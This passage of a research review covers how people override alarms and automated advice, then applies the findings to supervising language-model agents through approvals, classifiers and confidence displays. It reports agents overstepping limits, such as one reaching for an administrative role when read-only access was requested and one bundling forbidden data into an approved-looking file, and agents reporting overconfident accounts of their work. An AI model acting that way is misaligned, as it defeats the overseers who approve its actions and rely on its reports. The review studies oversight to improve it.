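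As with the used-car verdicts, the override rate alone doesn't show whether doctors overrode the right alerts. But if the rate is higher than the share of alerts that need no action, doctors must have overridden some that mattered. Out of 1,100 alerts of this kind, 100 would call for action. At 96%, the top of the range that O'Sullivan and colleagues report, doctors would have accepted at most 44 of the 1,100 and so missed at least 56 that mattered. This calculation requires a separate estimate of how many alerts matter, and someone has to review the cases to produce it.

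In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues collected, the rate of inappropriate overriding ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. Some of that variation must come from differences between hospitals and alerts, and some from differences in what reviewers considered appropriate. Only five of the 44 studies assessed what happened to patients.

A change in the rate is also hard to interpret. In April 2024, pharmacists at the Shanghai hospital revised a rule on doses of a nasal spray for children. The rule had flagged two to four prescriptions a month, and in May it flagged 3,022. Over the year, the hospital stopped 85% of the prescriptions flagged for this problem. Without them, the share of flagged prescriptions stopped would have been about 24% instead of 33%. The overall rate improved because the software had started to flag a common and easily corrected mistake, so the improvement doesn't show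 that doctors had become more willing to follow its other advice.

Removing alerts can have a similar effect. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before and after an American medical center stopped showing interaction alerts of intermediate severity. The number of interaction alerts fell from 19,217 to 4,461, and the acceptance rate rose from 2.1% to 3.9%, but the number of accepted alerts fell from roughly 400 to 170. The acceptance rate doesn't show whether patients were better off, which depends on how many of the 230 lost acceptances would have prevented harm and on what doctors did with the attention freed by nearly 15,000 fewer interruptions.

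At the Shanghai hospital, when a doctor gave a reason for keeping a prescription that had triggered a warning, an online pharmacist could review it. Pharmacists decided on 1,089 of these prescriptions and approved 80% of them. They disapproved of 220, and the doctors accepted that decision in 160 cases and rejected it in 60. These figures may not apply to the hospital's other overrides, because pharmacists reviewed only about 1% of all flagged prescriptions, and the software issued a prescription automatically if they hadn't responded within 30 seconds.

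## Do operators respond better to alarms that state their own reliability?

Designers can grade an alarm by how likely it is to be true instead of by severity, which is how many hospitals grade drug alerts. A likelihood grade is closer to the confidence that a language model reports. Psychologists have tested such alarms mostly in simulated control rooms and cockpits, where each false alarm interrupts the operator's other work.

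Operators depend on an alarm in two ways. Compliance means acting when the alarm goes off. Reliance, in the narrow sense that alarm researchers use, means continuing other work while the alarm is silent. An operator can therefore override the system by ignoring an alarm or by stepping in when no alarm has sounded. False alarms give operators a reason to comply less, and missed events give them a reason to rely less.

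How much an alarm deserves compliance depends on its positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are true:

positive predictive value = true alarms / (true alarms + false alarms)

The share of alarms that are true depends on how common the event is as well as on how good the alarm is. Suppose an alarm for chemical containers detects 80% of the faulty ones but also goes off for 40% of the good ones. If 50 of 1,000 containers are faulty, it goes off for 40 faulty containers and 380 of the 950 good ones, so only 40 of the 420 alarms (about 10%) are true. The alarm is right far more often when it stays silent, because 570 of the 580 containers it doesn't flag are good.

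A much better alarm has the same problem if faults are rare enough. If one container in 1,000 were faulty, an alarm that detected 99% of faults and went off for 1% of good containers would be wrong 91% of the times it went off.

### When nobody can check the alarm

In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) tested responses to the cruder of these alarms in four experiments with 256 people. In the first, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. They had five seconds to decide whether to send each container for rework, and they couldn't inspect it. At the same time, they did mental arithmetic to order supplies. They earned two points for a right decision and lost two for a wrong one, and the points counted towards a cash bonus.

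The researchers varied the share of faulty containers between groups, which changed how many alarms were true without changing the alarm itself. Students first practised on 100 containers with feedback and then saw the alarm's actual record. They knew how often it was right overall, but every alarm looked the same. The table shows what they did in the second half of the experiment.

| Faulty containers | Alarms that were true | Silences that were right | Ignored at least 90% of alarms | Acted on some (average share) | Acted on at least 90% |
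|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 98% | 7 people | 4 people (20%) | 1 person |
| 18% | 30% | 93% | 5 people | 5 people (47%) | 1 person |
| 33% | 50% | 86% | 4 people | 7 people (66%) | 1 person |
| 54% | 70% | 72% | None | 5 people (84%) | 6 people |
| 81% | 90% | 41% | None | None | 10 people |

When half or fewer of the alarms were true, 32 of 35 students ignored many of them. In the group with the fewest true alarms, students acted on about 16% of alarms on average.

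Most students acted on nearly all alarms or nearly none. Averaged together, their responses looked like probability matching, in which people match their response rate to the share of true alarms. In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss (1993) had found much more matching. About 90% of his 138 students matched when 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true.

Matching is a poor policy when people can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 30% of alarms are true, someone who ignores them all is right 70% of the time, while someone who acts on a random 30% is right only 58% of the time. Students lost two points for either kind of mistake, so their best policy was to ignore every alarm when fewer than half were true, and the cry-wolf effect was mostly sensible here. In a real plant, a missed fault might cost nine times as much as needless rework, so it would be worth acting on any alarm with more than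 a 10% chance of being true.

Manzey and colleagues recommend binding instructions for settings where operators can't check an alarm and a miss would be dangerous. Airline pilots already have such a rule for their collision-avoidance system.

Students trusted the alarm's silence too much when it was least reliable. In the group where most containers were faulty, 59% of the containers that didn't trigger the alarm were faulty too. All ten students would therefore have done better to rework every container, but only two came close to doing so.

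### When people can check

In the second experiment, another 80 students could open an image that always showed whether the container was faulty. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't place orders. Ignoring alarms became rare. In the groups where 10% or 30% of alarms were true, no student ignored 90% or more of them. Checking was the most common response in every group except the one where 90% of alarms were true.

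People responded correctly to 98% of alarms when only 10% were true, but to 82% when 70% were true, because they more often acted on the more reliable alarms without checking them.

Manzey and colleagues call checking mostly false alarms "over-checking" because it took time from the other task. In the three groups with the least reliable alarms, students placed about 61 orders per block of 100 containers, compared with 75 when they couldn't check. The lost orders were worth about 21 points.

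A rough estimate from the scoring suggests that most of this checking was worthwhile, and that students checked too much only when nearly all the alarms were false. Where 30% of alarms were true, a student who ignored them all would have been right 70% of the time, while students who could check were right 95% of the time. Each block had about 47 alarms, and replacing a wrong answer with a right one was worth four points, so checking gained about 47 points per block. Where 10% were true, it gained only 13.

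When the researchers lengthened the check to about 14 seconds in a third experiment with 60 students, people checked slightly less, but the overall pattern was the same.

Adding a third task had a larger effect. Another 60 students could use the quick check but also had to exchange coolant in the plant. When 10% of alarms were true, students now ignored most of them, and three of the 12 students in that group ignored more than 90%. When 70% were true, students acted on most alarms without checking. Students also checked fewer silences. When 93% of silences were right, they checked 9% of them, down from about 40% in the second experiment.

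Even so, people were still more willing to act on a doubtful alarm than to ignore one. When the check was quick and they had only two tasks, they checked most alarms that had a 10% chance of being true but acted directly on most of those with a 90% chance. Ignoring the 10% alarms or acting on the 90% alarms without a check would have been wrong one time in ten, and each error would have lost the same number of points. People may dislike missing a fault more than doing needless rework.

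*Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2016) found that the apparent stakes also affect how often people check a detector's messages. In the study, 72 students looked for a number in a blurry picture with help from an automatic detector. When the detector was prone to false alarms, students re-checked both its "target" and "no target" messages more often if the researchers called the task cancer screening rather than tissue categorisation. When the stakes seem high, false alarms may therefore reduce reliance on "no target" messages as well as compliance with "target" messages, although Manzey and colleagues found no such effect.

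### Alarms with several levels

A likelihood alarm gives graded warnings instead of just turning on or off. A red light might mean that a fault is very likely, and a yellow light that a fault is possible. This gives the operator some basis for treating two alarms differently.

*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) compared systems with two, three and four stages, counting the green light as a stage. In the same chemical-plant task, 44 students saw 100 containers, 30 of which were faulty, and couldn't check any. Each system gave 68 alerts, including 29 for faulty containers.

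| System | Alert | Alerts that were true | Alerts acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Three stages | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Four stages | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

Students responded less to the lower stages, and because they couldn't distinguish true from false alerts of the same colour, they must have ignored many true ones. With three stages, about 15 of the yellow alerts were true, and students would have acted on only three or four. With four stages, they would have ignored nearly all of the six true yellow alerts.

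The colours still helped students choose which alerts to ignore. The figures below assume that they acted equally often on true and false alerts of the same colour. Here d' compares how often they ignored false alerts with how often they ignored true ones.

| System | False alerts ignored | True alerts ignored | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages | 44% | 44% | 0.0 |
| Three stages | 73% | 40% | 0.9 |
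| Four stages | 77% | 30% | 1.3 |

Students made significantly fewer wrong decisions with three alarm stages than with two, and fewer still with four. They improved because they did less needless rework. Missed faults are the more dangerous error, but their number did not differ significantly between the systems, so the study doesn't show that graded alarms prevent them.

Wiczorek and colleagues report a similar pattern from an earlier experiment, in which people acted on about 70% of ordinary alarms. With a three-stage system, they acted on 99% of red alarms and 31% of yellow warnings. The three-stage system confined the cry-wolf effect to the yellow warnings, which people were usually right to ignore.

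Students largely treated yellow like green and amber like red, which turned four stages into two. The fourth stage may have helped for that reason rather than because it gave them more information. If so, an ordinary alarm that went off only at amber or above might work at least as well. It would give 34 alarms, 68% of them true, and the first chemical-plant experiment suggests that people would act on nearly all of them. They would then miss about seven faults, compared with about ten using the four-stage system, even though the alarm itself would miss more faults.

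Three-level alerts had no overall advantage over two-level ones in a task where people could see the danger for themselves. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots kept a cursor steady while watching a display of nearby aircraft. The three-level alert added a middle level for borderline cases. In the first of two experiments, with 12 pilots, the middle level sped up responses when the cursor was easy to control but slowed them when it was hard.

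An aid can also state its confidence as a number. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss (2009) showed 41 students simulated radar images for one second each. An aid then gave a confidence of 75%, 50% or 25% that the image contained a target, and these figures were accurate. With clear images, students reported a target on 77% of trials when the aid's confidence was 75%, 52% when it was 50%, and 34% when it was 25%.

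Students also reported more targets that weren't there when the aid was more confident. Their false-alarm rate was 26% when the aid was 25% confident and 63% when it was 75% confident. Some increase makes sense, because a target is more likely to be present at 75%. But their accuracy, calculated from the reported averages, was only about 70% at either confidence level. They would have scored 75% by always answering "yes" at 75% and "no" at 25%.

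The aid's reputation affected how people used its stated confidence. With poor images and a stated confidence of 75%, students reported a target on 85% of trials if they had read that the aid was highly advanced, and on 74% if they had read that it was obsolete.

Designers also have to choose which likelihood to state. *Not All Information Is Equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2020) compared the effects of disclosing different types, which aren't interchangeable. In the first experiment with the chemical-plant alarm, "detects 80% of faults" would have been accurate for all five groups, yet the chance that an alarm was true ranged from 10% to 90% across them. An operator who took 80% as that chance could be badly misled.

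### Pilots flying through ice

Showing confidence that changes from case to case has also helped experts in a realistic task. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) studied 30 instructor pilots in a moving flight simulator. Each flew 28 approaches with an aid that used a neural network to help detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The others also saw its continually updated confidence.

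The pilots who saw updates on the aid's confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. The reduction in stalls is stronger evidence than a change in trust or agreement, because the aid is meant to prevent stalls. The reversals suggest that pilots combined the aid's confidence with what the aircraft was doing. But the study compares more information with less, so it doesn't show whether a percentage would work better than a colour or a word.

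In another icing experiment, Sarter and colleagues compared a status display, which gives information about the icing, with a command display, which gives instructions to the pilot. Both improved performance when accurate. When they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, and the harm was greater with commands and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Wrong commands may have done more harm because a pilot who receives only a command has less to compare with other evidence.

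### Controllers who act before the alert

Air traffic controllers receive a conflict alert when two aircraft seem about to come too close together. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 of these alerts from American control centres. Of these, 45% were false, and the rate ranged from 28% to 58% across centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored true ones or responded more slowly. They often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared.

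A conference version of the research, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), covered 497 alerts from five centres. It also found that higher false-alert rates weren't associated with more cases of aircraft coming too close together.

*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, covers 607 conflict alerts. Controllers didn't respond to 62% of the alerts for aircraft flying between airports and 44% of those for aircraft near airports. None of the unanswered alerts led to an operational error. When controllers responded to a conflict, they acted before the alert 67% of the time. A compliance rate that counted only actions after an alert would make these controllers look far less attentive than they were.

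Wickens and colleagues see no need for major changes to the alert system, but Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that 81–87% of conflict alerts gave controllers no useful information. They warn that so many unhelpful alerts could make controllers less responsive to real emergencies, and recommend alerts that become more noticeable as a situation becomes more urgent.

The absence of errors provides only limited reassurance. The reported percentages imply roughly 300 unanswered conflict alerts, and a sample of that size would have about a 5% chance of containing no errors even if 1% of such cases led to one. Both analyses include five centres of the same type, and Wickens commented on the earlier one, so they may also share data.

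False-alarm rates can be much higher elsewhere. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts in West African airspace to be false.

Unlike the students in the first chemical-plant experiment, controllers have both professional training and a radar display to check. The field data can't separate the effects of the two, but the later experiments suggest that the display matters a good deal. Students with only brief practice also stopped ignoring most alarms once they could inspect the containers, unless they were too busy.

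After the students practiced on 100 containers with feedback, their estimates of the alarm's hits and errors were usually close to the true figures. But in the first experiment, knowing how reliable the alarm was gave many of them a good reason to ignore it, because that knowledge didn't help them tell which alarms were true.

Controllers had more difficulty when a conflict was hard to visualise from the aircraft's paths, their second source of evidence. They relied more on the system to warn them of these conflicts but complied less with its alerts. Wickens and colleagues suggest improving the alerts for such conflicts.

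## What follows for people who supervise language-model agents?

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that software developers supervise agents in at least four ways. They set limits in advance, plan the work with the agent, watch it run, and review the result. Many products also make the agent ask for approval before certain actions, and an agent may stop to ask a question. The agent could state its confidence at any of these points.

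### How often users approve, interrupt and answer questions

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic suggests that many users approve requests by reflex. The approval rate alone doesn't establish this, because most requests are probably for safe, routine commands that a perfect overseer would also approve. Users may also reject a harmless plan because they prefer a different approach.

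An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request was for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more requests.

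If people refuse 3% of ordinary requests and 13.6% of dangerous ones, d', which measures how well they tell the two apart, is about 0.8, and c, their general reluctance to override, is about 1.5. In the used-car experiment, d' was about 0.3 and c was at most 0.6. On this rough estimate, people notice some difference between dangerous and ordinary requests but are very reluctant to refuse either. However, the two refusal rates come from different people, and the testers had no project of their own to lose.

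In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing most of these requests with "auto mode", in which a classifier reviews each action and blocks the risky ones. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment and, as the programmer Simon Willison points out, would have let the other 11% through. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the classifier or the testers would have stopped a safe one. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. People then see mostly disputed cases, much as they do when a machine defers to them.

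Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how supervision changes with experience. People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. The share of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) that users interrupted also rose, from about 5% to 9%. Anthropic attributes this pattern to experienced users watching for problems instead of approving each step. That is plausible, but not every interruption is an override. Users interrupted to supply missing context or a correction in 32% of cases, and because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%.

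On complex tasks, Claude Code asks questions more often than users interrupt it. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of the cases where it stopped, it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it requested approval. This pattern suggests that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty, though Anthropic cautions that it may not stop at the right moments.

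### Scores for parts of an answer

Nobody appears to have compared percentages, words and ranges on an agent's actions. The closest experiments use long answers, fact-checking and quizzes.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* tested four displays on 192 Americans, who each answered eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini. Half of the model's answers were wrong. The first group saw no uncertainty information, and the second saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. The third saw the answer as a diagram of reasoning steps, with a score for each step and links showing whether the step supported or undermined the main claim. The fourth saw the answer with uncertain words highlighted in red. The d' values here are calculated from the reported averages.

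| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Wrong answers overridden | Right answers overridden | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 48% | 17% | 0.9 |
| Whole answer | 66% | 45% | 23% | 0.6 |
| Reasoning steps | 67% | 48% | 18% | 0.9 |
| Words | 73% | 43% | 11% | 1.0 |

Only the highlighted words changed agreement significantly, and no display detectably changed accuracy or how well people told right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the diagram did check less, clicking on a link for about 32% of questions and searching the web for about 25%, compared with 56% and 34% for people who saw no uncertainty. They may have felt that the diagram gave them enough information to judge the answer. The diagram also rearranged the text, so the scores themselves may not be responsible. Either way, an overseer who studies a detailed account of an agent's doubts may check less outside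 that account.

A display that tells people what to check may avoid this problem. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 18 people a limited budget for verifying long answers. Their system picked out the doubtful passages, ranked them by priority and suggested what to do about each. People verified more efficiently with it than with plain confidence cues, and reported a lower workload.

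### Evidence instead of a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on amplified oversight, compared showing people an AI's verdict with showing them only its evidence. Amplified oversight means using AI to help people supervise AI systems, including ones that may become more capable than their supervisors. People recruited online judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It ran 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that reached the most common verdict.

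The AI was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of the raters. Using the raters' majority vote for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then showed different parts of the AI's output to separate groups of about 72 raters each. The table covers the 280 low-confidence sentences.

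| What raters saw | Raters right when the AI was right | Raters right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Significantly less often than without help |

Evidence alone helped people when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. By the usual calculation, d' rose from about 0.9 to 1.2. The full output helped more when the AI was right, but it also led people to repeat the AI's mistakes, even though the AI's stated confidence was low on all of these sentences.

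Showing just the verdict and the confidence also made people significantly less accurate when the AI was wrong, while showing the verdict alone had no significant effect. The evidence against the confidence figure is weaker than the evidence against showing the full output, because a significant result for one display and a non-significant result for another don't establish that the two displays differ.

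With evidence for the raters and a majority vote, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. In a later round, the same pool of raters had become more practised, and their individual accuracy without help was 82.7%. Evidence no longer improved their judgements of the low-confidence sentences, and the full output made those judgements worse. A display that helps new overseers may therefore need retesting once they have experience.

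### Choosing when to let an AI act

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studies a situation closer to delegation. It paired 23 experienced quiz players with 16 AI systems in two tournaments. In one part of the game, the AI could answer without the team's approval, and a wrong answer could lose the team points. The team could respond by muting the AI. Eight of the nine teams gained from muting, and the teams captured 79% of the points that perfectly timed muting would have earned. They decided when to mute mostly from the AI's recent record. But 73% of the mutings came later than the ideal moment, often after the AI had lost the team points.

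In the other part, teams gave an answer, saw suggestions from two AI systems, each with a confidence figure and an explanation, and then chose a final answer. When they revised their answers, they rarely cited the confidence figures as their reason (2.2% of decisions). Decisions that did follow the figures were right only 52.3% of the time. For example, one system answered "carbon" with 93% confidence, while the other gave the right answer, nitrogen, with 87%.

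Different people built the quiz systems, so 90% confidence from one didn't mean the same as 90% from another. People who supervise agents built on several models could have the same difficulty. The exact percentage matters less than this mismatch between scales, because the systems used models that are now old, such as GPT-4.1, and one of the researchers identified the teams' reasons from video.

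### What doesn't carry over from single predictions

A task can involve hundreds of actions, so overseers need to know whether a confidence figure covers the next action or the whole task. If each of an agent's 50 actions has an independent 99.5% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 78%. For 200 actions it is 37%. An overseer could sensibly approve each of those 200 requests, and the task would still probably contain an error. Agents can correct some of their mistakes, but an early mistake can also spoil later steps.

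Checking an agent's work partway through a task may help. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) uses the expected time for confirming, diagnosing, correcting and redoing work to decide when an agent should pause. In a test with 48 people, these pauses cut task completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them.

An agent's actions should also contain far fewer errors than the answers in most experiments on machine advice, where a quarter to a half were often wrong. Most warnings will then be false unless they are very precise, as with alarms for rare faults. Long runs of good work may also make people less watchful. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers were each given six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automated checks didn't reveal.

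The programmers fixed the hidden defect in only 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the final code at four or five out of five. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects straight after a task with a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, though the difference remained significant after adjusting for task difficulty.

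A passed check works rather like a "high confidence" label. The programmers had read that the checks covered only basic functions, but many still missed what the checks left out. Dhanorkar reports that developers treat test results as guarantees that an agent's code is correct.

Agents also differ from the forecasters in the weather experiments because they report confidence in their own work, whereas the forecasters gave probabilities for events they didn't control. An agent that has misunderstood a task may report high confidence because of the same misunderstanding that made its work wrong. If a malicious web page has hijacked the agent, its account of what it is doing may also be unreliable.

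An agent's confidence that an action will work does not indicate whether the action is allowed. Anthropic describes a case in which an employee requested read-only access to billing records and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. The role would presumably have worked, so an accurate confidence figure could have been close to 100%.

### When each step looks harmless

An approval request may not include enough information to judge whether an action is allowed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the full invoice data into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know what is in the file.

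Eighty unpaid volunteers each approved or refused 12 requests of this kind, half of which broke the user's rules. Twenty people saw each display. The last two displays contained the same facts, but the final one linked the relevant earlier steps and stated their combined effect. The values of d' and c are calculated from the reported percentages.

| Display | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | d' | c | Median time |
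|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45% | 8% | 1.3 | 0.8 | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 57% | 10% | 1.4 | 0.6 | 23 seconds |
| Details, user's rules and full log | 68% | 13% | 1.6 | 0.3 | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, with the combined effect | 76% | 14% | 1.8 | 0.2 | 33 seconds |

People caught more unsafe requests as they got more relevant information, partly because they got better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones and partly because they became more willing to refuse. Most of the improvement came from the added facts. The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. When violations depended on several linked steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with each of these displays.

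The high share of unsafe requests makes all four displays look better than they would if unsafe requests were rarer. If only one request in 100 were unsafe and people refused at the rates in the last row, about 95% of the requests they refused would be safe.

A better display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 people look for errors in a web-browsing agent's work. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster but didn't meaningfully affect their accuracy. When people using the new display missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than people using the older one.

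### How well calibrated are models now?

Calibration varies greatly with the task. The table shows how far models' average stated confidence exceeded their success rate in tests from 2026.

| Task | Model | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing software, judged after the fix | GPT-5.2-Codex | 38 points |
| Fixing software, judged after the fix | Gemini 3 Pro | 55 points |
| Fixing software, judged after the fix | Claude Opus 4.5 | 34 points |
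| Command-line tasks, judged beforehand | GLM-5.2 | 13–15 points |
| Command-line tasks, judged beforehand | Qwen3.5-9B | 38–41 points |
| Open conjectures in geometry | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 51 points |
| Question answering by agents | GPT-5.6 Sol | About 16 points |
| Spotting AI-generated portraits | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.1 points |

The software figures come from *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), and the command-line figures from *Blind Spots* (2026). Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested the conjectures in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* They had the model choose 100 problems that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. Its estimates then averaged 62%, and it settled 10%. This selection favours problems where the model's estimates are too high, so the gap would probably be smaller on problems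 that someone else had picked.

The question-answering result comes from *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), which also found Claude Fable 5 close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it wasn't. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), Fable 5 was nearly six points underconfident. Another general test, *ConfidenceBench* (2026), found average calibration errors of about seven points for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 and 34 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. So language models aren't always badly overconfident, but the largest gaps in the table are on difficult, multi-step work, which is what people use agents for.

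Developers can correct the average by comparing past confidence with past results, but this is worth doing only if the scores separate successes from failures. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' scores were useful for ranking cases but unreliable as probabilities. Kaddour and colleagues found weaker separation on software tasks. When models judged finished code, a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure only 51% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models did slightly better before they had seen any code, at 53% to 64%, though the difference could be chance.

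In one case, a model estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand and 82% after reading a plausible but faulty fix. Asking the models to look for bugs reduced their overconfidence. But it lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's scores for good and bad fixes about equally, so a simple statistical correction would have worked better.

Training may help more. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes small agents whose developers rewarded them for confidence that matched the outcome. The agents learned to recognise earlier which tasks they would fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail.

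Replacing numbers with words wouldn't avoid the problem. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) found that the wording of seven models didn't reliably match internal signs of their confidence. But in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) trained small models to hedge when their answers were inconsistent.

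### An example with 1,000 actions

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, and its calibrated confidence is 99.5% for 800 of them, 95% for 150 and 80% for 50. The expected number of errors is 4 + 7.5 + 10 = 21.5. Suppose also that one error is as bad as having to do 50 checks, and that a check always catches an error. By the rule for the car buyer, the overseer should then check any action with a confidence below 1 − 1/50, or 98%.

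When the display shows percentages, the overseer checks 200 actions and misses four errors. If a check counts as one unit and a missed error as 50, the total is 200 + 4 × 50 = 400. If the display instead shows "high confidence" for everything above 90% and the overseer checks only the rest, the overseer makes 50 checks and misses 11.5 errors, for a total of 625. The total is 1,075 for approving everything and 1,000 for checking everything.

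The label does worse here only because its cut-off is in the wrong place. A label with a cut-off at 98% would also cost 400. But the right cut-off depends on how harmful an error would be, and wrongly deleting a customer database is worse than wrongly deleting a temporary file. A percentage lets the overseer use a different cut-off for each.

The next table changes one assumption at a time. In the second column, every group has three times as many errors as the stated confidence implies. In the last two columns, the confidence is calibrated but the overseer catches only some of the errors in the actions they check.

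| Policy | Original example | Three times the errors | Checks catch half | Checks catch 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 1,075 | 3,225 | 1,075 | 1,075 |
| Check below 90% | 625 | 1,775 | 875 | 1,057 |
| Check below 98% | 400 | 800 | 838 | 1,156 |
| Check everything | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,538 | 1,929 |

If the real error rate is three times the stated one, the overseer loses twice as much as before but still checks the right actions. Actions marked 99.5% are then wrong 1.5% of the time, which is below the 2% at which a check is worthwhile. Checking everything is better only when the real error rate is more than four times the stated one.

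If the agent instead gave its average of 97.85% for every action, the figure would still be calibrated, but the overseer would have to check all 1,000. If the agent gave 99% for every action, much as Gemini 3 Pro did on average before attempting the software tasks, the overseer would check none and lose 1,075.

Careless checking removes most of the benefit of a better format. Showing the percentage instead of the label saves 225 units when checks catch every error, but only about 38 when they catch half. If overseers caught only 13.6% of errors, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught, checking 200 actions would be worse than approving everything. Those checks have to catch at least four of the 17.5 errors, or 23%, to be worth the time.

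This assumes that a careless check takes as long as a careful one, which overstates the time people spend when they click "approve" by reflex. People might also check an action marked 80% more carefully than one of many identical requests. Nobody seems to have measured that for agents, though it would be one of the most useful things to know about confidence formats.

### Which design choices have support?

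Some design choices have support from experiments with agents. Others rest on studies of different tasks or on arithmetic.

| Design choice | Status | Basis and main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Let an automated reviewer handle routine approvals | Tested on agents | Anthropic found that it caught far more dangerous commands than people did, but was testing its own product |
| Show an action's combined effect with earlier steps, beside the user's rules | Tested on agents | Hossain and colleagues used prepared requests, and the advantage over a full log is uncertain |
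| Pause at useful points during a task | Tested on agents | *When Should Users Check?* measured time and preference, which may not reflect safety |
| Show evidence before a verdict or confidence | Inferred | Jain and colleagues studied fact-checking, and the benefit disappeared with practice |
| Give a percentage, or set a label's cut-off where checking starts to pay | Inferred | Weather experiments and the arithmetic above |
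| Correct the agent's confidence using its past results before displaying it | Inferred | Kaddour and colleagues measured agents' calibration, but not how overseers respond |
| Show separately whether an action is likely to work and whether it is allowed | Inferred | Follows from cases where an effective action exceeds the user's permission |
| Insert harmless test requests to measure how many errors overseers catch | Inferred | Anthropic used this method for research, not as a routine safeguard |

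If a classifier handles the routine requests, overseers will have fewer decisions to make, and a larger share of them will be difficult. A clear account of the few requests that reach a person then matters more than a confidence percentage on each of hundreds of harmless commands.

### What European law requires

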